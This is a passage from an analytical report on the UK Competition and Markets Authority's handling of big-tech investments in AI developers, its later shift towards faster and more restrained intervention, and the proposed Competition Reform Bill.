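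Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic and had no seat on its board. It had a right to be consulted on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. The CMA thought Anthropic had arranged its suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them, and found that most of Anthropic's contact with Google concerned technical matters. It saw no sign in the companies' internal documents that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy.

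Part of this reasoning shows why the campaigners wanted the CMA to judge the deals together. The CMA treated Amazon's presence as a second powerful investor as a reason to think that Google could not dominate Anthropic. That makes sense if the worry is control by one company, but a second large backer makes things worse if the worry is that the big cloud companies together have power over every leading developer. UK merger law is designed to assess control, which requires looking at each relationship separately.

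The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because the deal was too small in the UK. But it said that Amazon's rights to consult and advise Anthropic could in principle contribute to such a finding, as could its cloud and distribution contracts. Google's deal might have been big enough. In the CMA's data on 14 chatbots, Google's Gemini had 10–20% of UK visits in April 2024 and Anthropic's Claude had 5–10%, so their combined share could have been above or below the 25% threshold.

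### Microsoft and Inflection

The campaigners considered Inflection the clearest case of a large company removing a rival. They said Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff and agreed to pay $620 million to license its technology and $30 million to head off legal claims over the hiring. Inflection had launched a new model only 12 days before the deal became public. The campaigners doubted that anyone would hear from the company again.

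Microsoft told the CMA that Inflection's employees had individually resigned and accepted new jobs, as people do in a free labour market. The CMA focused instead on the transfer to Microsoft of almost the whole team and access to everything it had built. Inflection and its shareholders had to waive their legal claims before Microsoft made the job offers, and the team then continued at least the consumer side of its old work at Microsoft. Because of this continuity, the CMA treated the deal as buying part of a business rather than hiring a number of people who happened to have the same employer.

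The CMA accepted the campaigners' argument that mass hiring can be a merger, which makes it harder to use hiring to avoid UK merger control, but it disagreed with them about the effect on competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by UK visits in February 2024, and its audience barely grew that spring while many rivals' audiences grew. Competitors told the CMA that they did not see Pi's main selling point, its emotional intelligence, as a serious threat. None of the business customers who had considered Inflection's model could name a feature that made it more attractive than established alternatives.

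A small market share is weak evidence that buying a young company is harmless, because the harm in a killer acquisition is the loss of the competitor the company might have become. The CMA recognised this, and its guidelines do not require it to prove that a start-up's future products would have succeeded. The CMA examined Inflection's plans and thought the company would have struggled to win customers and achieve its ambitions.

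The CMA was less thorough about what Microsoft gained. The campaigners had argued that Inflection's team would help Microsoft strengthen its hold on office software, operating systems and cloud computing. The CMA assessed only the loss of competition between Microsoft and Inflection in chatbots and foundation models. It knew about the other partnerships across the industry, but its guidance discourages assessing in detail any changes that would happen with or without the merger. The closest it came to considering the deals as a group was treating OpenAI's products as Microsoft's.

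### What the law prevented and what the CMA chose

Joel Bamford, who signed the decisions on OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic, wrote on LinkedIn in March 2025 that the CMA had not given the OpenAI partnership "a clean bill of health". According to the BBC, he said merger control had to stay within the remit set by Parliament. This is a fair answer to critics who think the CMA should have ruled on competition without jurisdiction, but some of the limits came from the CMA's own earlier choices.

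In 2019 officials noticed Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI and decided it did not merit an investigation. AI was at an early stage, and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. Without UK sales, it was unlikely to meet the size tests, so an investigation would probably have failed anyway. By the time OpenAI became important in Britain, the deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had passed.

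The law has a gap because a large company can gain influence over a developer while the developer is too small for the CMA to review, and keep that influence as the developer grows. The hybrid test that took effect in 2025 helps only if the developer already has some UK presence when the large company gains its influence.

The CMA had more freedom in February 2023. ChatGPT had been out for two months, and Microsoft was investing another $10 billion in OpenAI and had sent the CMA a briefing note about the new agreement. The CMA decided not to investigate because it thought Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that the new agreement did not change this. Cardell had become permanent chief executive two months earlier.

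Officials who later read documents from the period found that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. An inquiry in early 2023 would have considered the same question of de facto control, but while Microsoft's exclusive computing contract was still in force and before the 2024 investors arrived. It might still have found no control, but the case for control would have been stronger.

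The inquiry's length mattered for the same reason. The CMA judged the partnership as it stood in March 2025 and gave particular weight to a change in the computing contract that the companies had announced only six weeks earlier. Bamford said the case took so long because the relationship kept changing. That is true, but it also means the delay helped Microsoft. The inquiry may have encouraged the companies to loosen their ties, although the CMA linked the new terms to OpenAI's demand for computing power.

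The CMA also had powers that do not depend on a merger. Article 19 and the other groups had asked it to consider the Competition Act 1998, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition, whoever controls the companies. The CMA did not announce an investigation under that Act in any of the five decisions. A case against the Mistral, Amazon and Google contracts, which were non-exclusive, would have been difficult to build. OpenAI's exclusive arrangements with Microsoft were a more obvious target, and the CMA did not explain in its decision why it did not investigate them. It was already investigating the cloud market, and it could consider SMS designation under the 2024 Act.

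### The EU and the US

European and American regulators did not block these partnerships either. The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal* notes that the European Commission reached its own decision on Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024. The Commission concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control. EU merger law requires "decisive influence", a higher bar than the UK's "material influence", so the CMA had wider power than the Commission.

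Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, complained in spring 2024 that deals like Inflection's escaped the usual scrutiny. The Commission regarded the hiring as a merger, but dropped the case that September after the EU's highest court ruled that national authorities could not refer a deal to the Commission if they had no power to review it themselves. The CMA could still rule on the deal's effect on competition, which the Commission could not.

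The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) came closer to what the campaigners wanted by studying the Microsoft/OpenAI, Amazon/Anthropic and Google/Anthropic partnerships together. In a January 2025 report, its staff warned that such deals could limit rivals' access to computing power and talent, make it costly for developers to change suppliers, and give the large companies sensitive information. The staff did not decide whether any of the deals broke the law.

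### The developers after the decisions

OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft, whereas developers should have become more dependent on their backers if the CMA had missed a case of real control. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed new terms under which Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over computing capacity and held about 27% of OpenAI's restructured business. The following week, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud division. But it was still tied to Microsoft, because the October agreement also committed it to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

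In September 2025, ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, much more than Microsoft had, and became its biggest shareholder. The campaigners had expected Microsoft's small stake to grow into something like its position at OpenAI, but by then it had not.

The critics were closer to the truth about Inflection. It survived, but by August 2024 it was limiting free use of Pi to save computing power while it built products for businesses. That November its new chief executive, Sean White, said it was no longer trying to build next-generation models. The deal ended Inflection's attempt to compete at the frontier, but this does not prove that Microsoft removed a rival that would have succeeded, because the CMA had expected Inflection to struggle even without the deal.

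When the Google review closed, Anthropic insisted that it was "an independent company", the East Anglian Daily Times reported. Its Claude models compete directly with Google's Gemini, and its later contracts gave it enough suppliers that no single backer seems able to dictate to it. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million of Google's AI chips while keeping Amazon as its main cloud provider. A month later it committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, which agreed to invest up to $5 billion in return. But all three of the largest cloud companies had by then agreed to finance the same developer, which is the kind of concentration the campaigners had asked the CMA to examine.

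## Cardell's defence of early and proportionate intervention

Cardell herself raised concerns in Washington in April 2024 that the same few technology firms appeared across the AI industry as suppliers, investors and distributors. She wanted the CMA to act before they could decide how the industry developed. In later speeches she talked more about speed, restraint and investor confidence. Across these speeches, her position is that a regulator can step in early as long as it asks for no more than the problem requires.

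### Why she wanted to act early

In Washington, Cardell said that, with hindsight, competition authorities could almost certainly have responded faster to the large digital platforms over the previous 10 to 15 years. Technology markets can "tip", meaning that one firm's lead attracts more customers until rivals can no longer catch up. The winner can then use its strength in that market to take over another, for instance by bundling a new product with one that people already depend on.

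Cardell thought AI was vulnerable to both. The biggest technology firms could use their hold on inputs and distribution to steer the new market. They also had good reason to, because AI might threaten some of their existing businesses.

Cardell also argued that a variety of models would improve resilience by limiting the damage when one of them went wrong. Finance, healthcare and defence were all likely to use these models, and she did not want those sectors to depend on a handful of firms.

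Cardell defended reviewing partnerships partly as a way to find out what they involved. She said some were so opaque that the CMA might not be able to assess them without its merger powers, and that some companies might have structured their deals to avoid the merger rules. She also argued that each review would help clarify where the rules applied, which would benefit businesses too.

This only partly worked. After the Inflection decision, companies knew that hiring almost a whole team can count as a merger. After Mistral, they could be fairly confident that a stake below 1% with a non-exclusive cloud contract would not. The OpenAI review took the longest and gave them the least guidance, because the CMA could not say where influence ends and control begins. Cardell also did not address a problem of fairness, which is that the companies under review pay for the process, while the clarity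 mostly benefits companies that make similar deals later.

### What it costs to be early or late

Whether the CMA should act on an uncertain concern depends on how likely the concern is to be right, how much harm the action would prevent and what the action would cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a partnership would do £200 million of harm if the CMA's fears are correct. A review that would prevent all of that harm and cost £10 million in fees and delay is worth carrying out if the fears have more than a 5% chance of being correct. A ban that would prevent the same harm but lose £150 million of benefits is worth imposing only if that chance is above 75%.

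A regulator can justify a cheaper measure earlier, which is the best reason to think that "early" and "proportionate" are compatible. But the measure also has to work. If voluntary principles cost £1 million to follow and prevent only £2 million of harm because most firms ignore them, the CMA would need to be at least 50% sure that the problem exists for the principles to be worth having.

The CMA risks the "false positive" CCIA warned about if it acts early on a mistaken concern and a developer loses the backer it needed to compete. If it waits and the market tips towards one firm, the CMA will have to write rules for a company that already has the customers and the money, and some lost rivals will not come back.

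So far the market for models has not tipped as Cardell feared. By late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were each buying computing power from several large suppliers. This weakens the most urgent version of her warning, but her concern about distribution largely remains, because a developer with an excellent model can still lose if most people use whichever assistant comes with their phone or office software.

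### From principles to the 4Ps

Cardell (2024) took a different tone that November in *Supporting growth and unlocking the opportunities of AI*. She wrote that "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation can stymie innovation and stunt growth", and said this was why the CMA had published principles for AI. She praised the largest technology firms for their progress and their investment in the UK, and promised to protect opportunities for start-ups.

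Cardell's account left out much of what the CMA had done. It began with principles, but by November 2024 it had also opened reviews of all five AI deals, and Cardell had promised in Washington to use every legal power available.

By September 2025, when Cardell spoke to the BVCA's investors, restraint had become a programme. She called the 4Ps the most significant change to the way the CMA works since it opened. The clearest commitments were about time:

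| Stage of a merger review | Before | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-notification | About 70 working days | 40 working days |
| Phase 1, simple cases | 35 working days | 25 working days |

Together these would cut a simple review from about 21 weeks to 13. Cardell also said that the CMA's orders would expire after a fixed period unless it had a strong reason to keep them, and that it would weigh the costs to businesses before starting new work on a market. A new Growth and Investment Council, which includes the BVCA, would advise the CMA on what businesses need.

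Faster reviews do not always favour the companies. The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023. If it had spent 40 working days on pre-notification and the statutory 40 on Phase 1, it would have decided by about April 2024, well before the two companies loosened their ties. Officials might not have got through the documents in that time, but an earlier decision could well have been tougher.

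### Leaving global deals to others

Cardell told the same investors that the CMA was now more likely to investigate mergers that have a UK-specific effect or need a UK-specific remedy. For other global deals, action by foreign authorities might be enough to protect British customers. She also told a London antitrust conference that the CMA would intervene in fewer global deals, according to GRIP's *CMA head says regulator will interfere in fewer global deals*.

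For an ordinary takeover by a multinational, this changes how the CMA applies its policy more than the policy itself. EU and US regulators will usually examine the deal anyway, and a third investigation may add costs without any extra protection.

AI partnerships are different, because the European Commission has narrower powers over them than the CMA, and the FTC's staff studied some of them without ruling on any. If the CMA leaves the next such deal to others, there may be nobody who can rule on it. The CMA would also lose the information Cardell said in Washington she could get only through merger powers. For these deals, her new policy is a retreat from what she said in April 2024.

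Critics can read the whole change of tone the same way. Starmer attacked regulators in October 2024, and Cardell's post about growth followed in November. Ministers replaced the CMA's chair in January and sent the CMA a new steer in February. Cardell had warned in Washington against "sleepwalking into systemic change", but she did not discuss the AI partnerships in her September 2025 speech to investors.

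Some evidence also suggests continuity. Growth had been part of the CMA's strategy since early 2023, before Labour took office, and Cardell had already said in Washington that the largest firms had an important role in AI. Most people would adjust their emphasis between competition lawyers, her audience in Washington, and investors, her audience in 2025. She told the investors that the reforms were "not about changing our fundamental purpose". The CMA also depended less on merger control after its digital markets powers came into force in January 2025.

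What the CMA did with those powers is better evidence than her tone.

### Google's search engine

The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft* reports that in October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having SMS in search, and Apple and Google as having it in mobile platforms. In early June 2026, the CMA ordered Google to improve how it credits sources in AI search and to give publishers a way to opt out, according to an Indian Express headline on NewsNow's *Competition and Markets Authority news* page.

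AI search features answer questions using material from websites, so readers may never visit the sites. A publisher that depends on Google for its readers is in a weak position to object. An opt-out gives it some bargaining power, but only if the publisher can use it and keep its place in the ordinary search results.

In September 2026 the CMA proposed letting AI assistants such as ChatGPT appear on the choice screens it was already planning to require from Google. These screens would offer people a choice of search services when they first use an Android phone or open the Chrome browser, and once a year after that. Cardell said the CMA was "responding quickly" to people's growing use of assistants for search.

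The benefit to challengers is less certain than it first appeared. Koopman (2026) reported in *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans* that the CMA was still consulting on which assistants would qualify and was considering technical and security requirements. Some conditions are sensible for a product that millions of people may choose as their default. But strict ones could keep out the small developers that Cardell says she wants to protect, while OpenAI could probably meet them easily.

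### Microsoft's office software

Microsoft's case comes closest to what Cardell described in Washington, where she said productivity software could give its owner power over AI. In March 2026 the CMA decided to investigate whether Microsoft should have SMS in business software. According to the technology news site DIGIT, Cardell said the CMA was "getting ahead of emerging issues" and wanted a level playing field as companies built AI into everyday software.

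The CMA opened the investigation on 14 May. On 16 October it proposed to designate Microsoft, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) page gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. The designation would cover five activities, including Microsoft's operating systems and its office suite. The CMA has listed AI features in office software among the subjects it may take up next. This matters to developers whose assistants compete with Microsoft's Copilot, because an assistant is far less useful at work if it cannot operate properly inside Word or Excel.

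Microsoft promised in May to work "quickly and constructively" with the CMA, according to ITPro's *Microsoft to face UK competition probe over business software practices*. By the autumn it opposed the designation. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) summarises the company's objections: customers choose its products for their value and can use alternatives alongside them, the proposed scope is too broad, and commercial success does not prove entrenched power.

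The last point is right but incomplete. The CMA needs to know whether dissatisfied customers could leave, and its *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) page shows that it commissioned research on that question.

Google and the Open Cloud Coalition supported the designation. Google's support deserves somewhat less weight because Google competes with Microsoft in both cloud computing and office software. The coalition cited an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that Microsoft's licensing costs the UK public sector about £60 million a year, but this figure concerns software licences rather than AI.

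Designation would not itself impose any rules, and the CMA (2026) stressed when it opened the case that designation does not assume wrongdoing. This approach is proportionate but slow. In July 2025, the CMA found that Microsoft's licensing reduced competition in cloud services. A post on an Oxford University law blog warned that month that relying on SMS to fix the problem would add legal steps, and that the CMA's Board might delay or refuse to act. The Board took eight months to decide to open an investigation, and the earliest possible designation will come almost three years after Cardell's Washington speech.

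CCIA argues that the CMA could deal with a dominant firm later. The CMA is using a tool that allows this, but the process takes long enough for a firm to gain a large lead before the first rule applies.

While the investigation continued, the CMA relied on voluntary changes in cloud computing. In March 2026 Microsoft and Amazon agreed to address the fees they charge customers to move data out and to make their services work better with those of rivals. This brought some change sooner than an order could have. But by October the CMA thought the two companies could do more, and in November it asked developers for further evidence, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

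Some challengers think the CMA relies too much on such promises. In *CMA*, a post on his personal blog, Lawson (2026) accused the regulator of "timidity" for accepting voluntary commitments from Apple and Google after designating them. He suspected that the appointment of a former Amazon executive as chair was to blame, but offered no direct evidence. Lawson's podcast appears on the website of Vivaldi, a browser that competes with Chrome.

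He also quoted a report in which the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, urged ministers to issue a new steer making clear that "proactive, rapid and bold enforcement is pro-growth". The government replied that it backed the CMA to use its tools "as robustly as it considers necessary". This was noticeably more supportive than what ministers had told the CMA in early 2025.

### Meta's Muse agent

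The CMA acted most quickly on Muse, using consumer law rather than competition law. Meta told the CMA about its plans several weeks before the UK launch on 24 November 2026 and, after discussions with officials, changed its terms to make them fairer to customers. The CMA said it would keep reviewing how Muse worked in practice. It wanted people to understand what an agent can access, be able to control how much it does without asking, and find no surprises in the terms about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

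The CMA could negotiate from a strong position because the 2024 Act lets it decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law and impose fines. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA had opened 20 investigations under these powers by October 2026, including one into Microsoft, and had imposed over £11.8 million in fines since April.

Muse is a good example of what Cardell means by early and proportionate intervention. Customers got better terms on the first day, and Meta did not have to delay the launch for a formal investigation. But the CMA did not say which terms had changed, so outsiders cannot judge how much it achieved. Fair terms also do not stop Meta from using its social networks to favour Muse over other agents, which would be a matter for competition law.

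In 2026, the CMA still appears to be scrutinising large technology firms, but its focus has largely shifted from who owns or influences AI developers to how their products reach customers. This answers the charge of a general retreat, but not the complaint of campaigners who wanted the CMA to prevent the partnerships from concentrating power.

### The Competition Reform Bill

Some of Cardell's reforms may become law. In the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, the government announced a Competition Reform Bill, which would also change who decides the biggest merger cases. The UK Government's *The King’s Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) sets out the bill's aims, and a consultation that closed on 31 March gave more detail.

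Ministers proposed closed lists of what the CMA may consider when deciding whether it has jurisdiction. It could consider only shareholdings, voting and board rights, vetoes, access to information and commercial ties when deciding whether an investor has material influence. It could no longer use any measure it chose for the share of supply test. Companies would also have up to 20 working days, instead of ten, to agree a remedy at the end of Phase 1.

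Investors who had asked for clearer rules were disappointed. The industry body UK Private Capital welcomed the lists in *Refining our competition regime* (2026) but expected them to change little. Before the CMA can calculate a share of supply, it must decide which goods or services to count and where, and the Bill would leave that choice open. A company might have 30% of visits to chatbots but only 5% of all online searches, so the choice of category can decide the case. The list of influences also mostly repeats what the CMA already considers.

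UK Private Capital wanted a test based on market share, and wanted the EU's higher threshold of "decisive influence" to replace material influence. The second change would make the rules more predictable, but it would have a serious drawback for anyone who shares Cardell's April 2024 concerns. Microsoft's "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI would no longer be enough to give the CMA jurisdiction, even over a new deal on the same terms. Keeping the lower threshold preserves Cardell's power to intervene early, whether or not she uses it.

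The investors also pointed out that the proposed measures of supply, such as revenue, costs and units sold, fit free digital services badly. This matters for AI because the CMA used visits to chatbot websites in the Inflection case, and a closed list that left out usage could make such a case harder to bring. Adding usage would make the test more realistic but would not narrow the CMA's reach.

The plan to change who decides Phase 2 cases caused more argument. An independent panel currently decides them, as it did when it blocked Microsoft's purchase of Activision, and the law bars CMA Board members from taking part. Under the proposals, committees that include Board members would decide instead, and at least half of each committee would be non-executives or outside experts. Ministers think this would make decisions more consistent and accountability clearer. The CMA supported the change,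 according to Gordons' *CMA Responds to DBT’s Consultation on Refining the UK’s Competition Regime* (2026).

UK Private Capital agreed that separate panels can be inconsistent, but its members worried about independence and giving more power to the CMA's executives. It wanted companies to be able to see the CMA's file and appeal decisions on their merits. Today they can only ask a court to review whether the CMA acted lawfully and reasonably. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* identified a risk that politics might influence decisions, or appear to. That fear is reasonable, because ministers replaced the chair in 2025 to send a message about growth. McDonald explained in *DBT's consultation on Refining our Competition Regime* that the consumer group Which? thought the government had too little evidence for several of its proposals.

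The consultation also proposed stronger powers to investigate algorithms, for example by making a company produce simulated outputs. The government left these powers out of its summary of the Bill, though Norton Rose Fulbright cautioned that they might return. *Compete Overhaul* warned that the powers could burden start-ups whose main product is an algorithm.

The Competition Reform Bill stalled when Starmer left office and the new government reconsidered its programme. Ministers have since moved ahead with other legislation, and UK Parliament's *European Partnership Bill* (2026) page records that they introduced that bill on 26 November 2026. In early December there was no sign that they had introduced the Competition Reform Bill, and the Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime* page still said that officials were analysing the responses.
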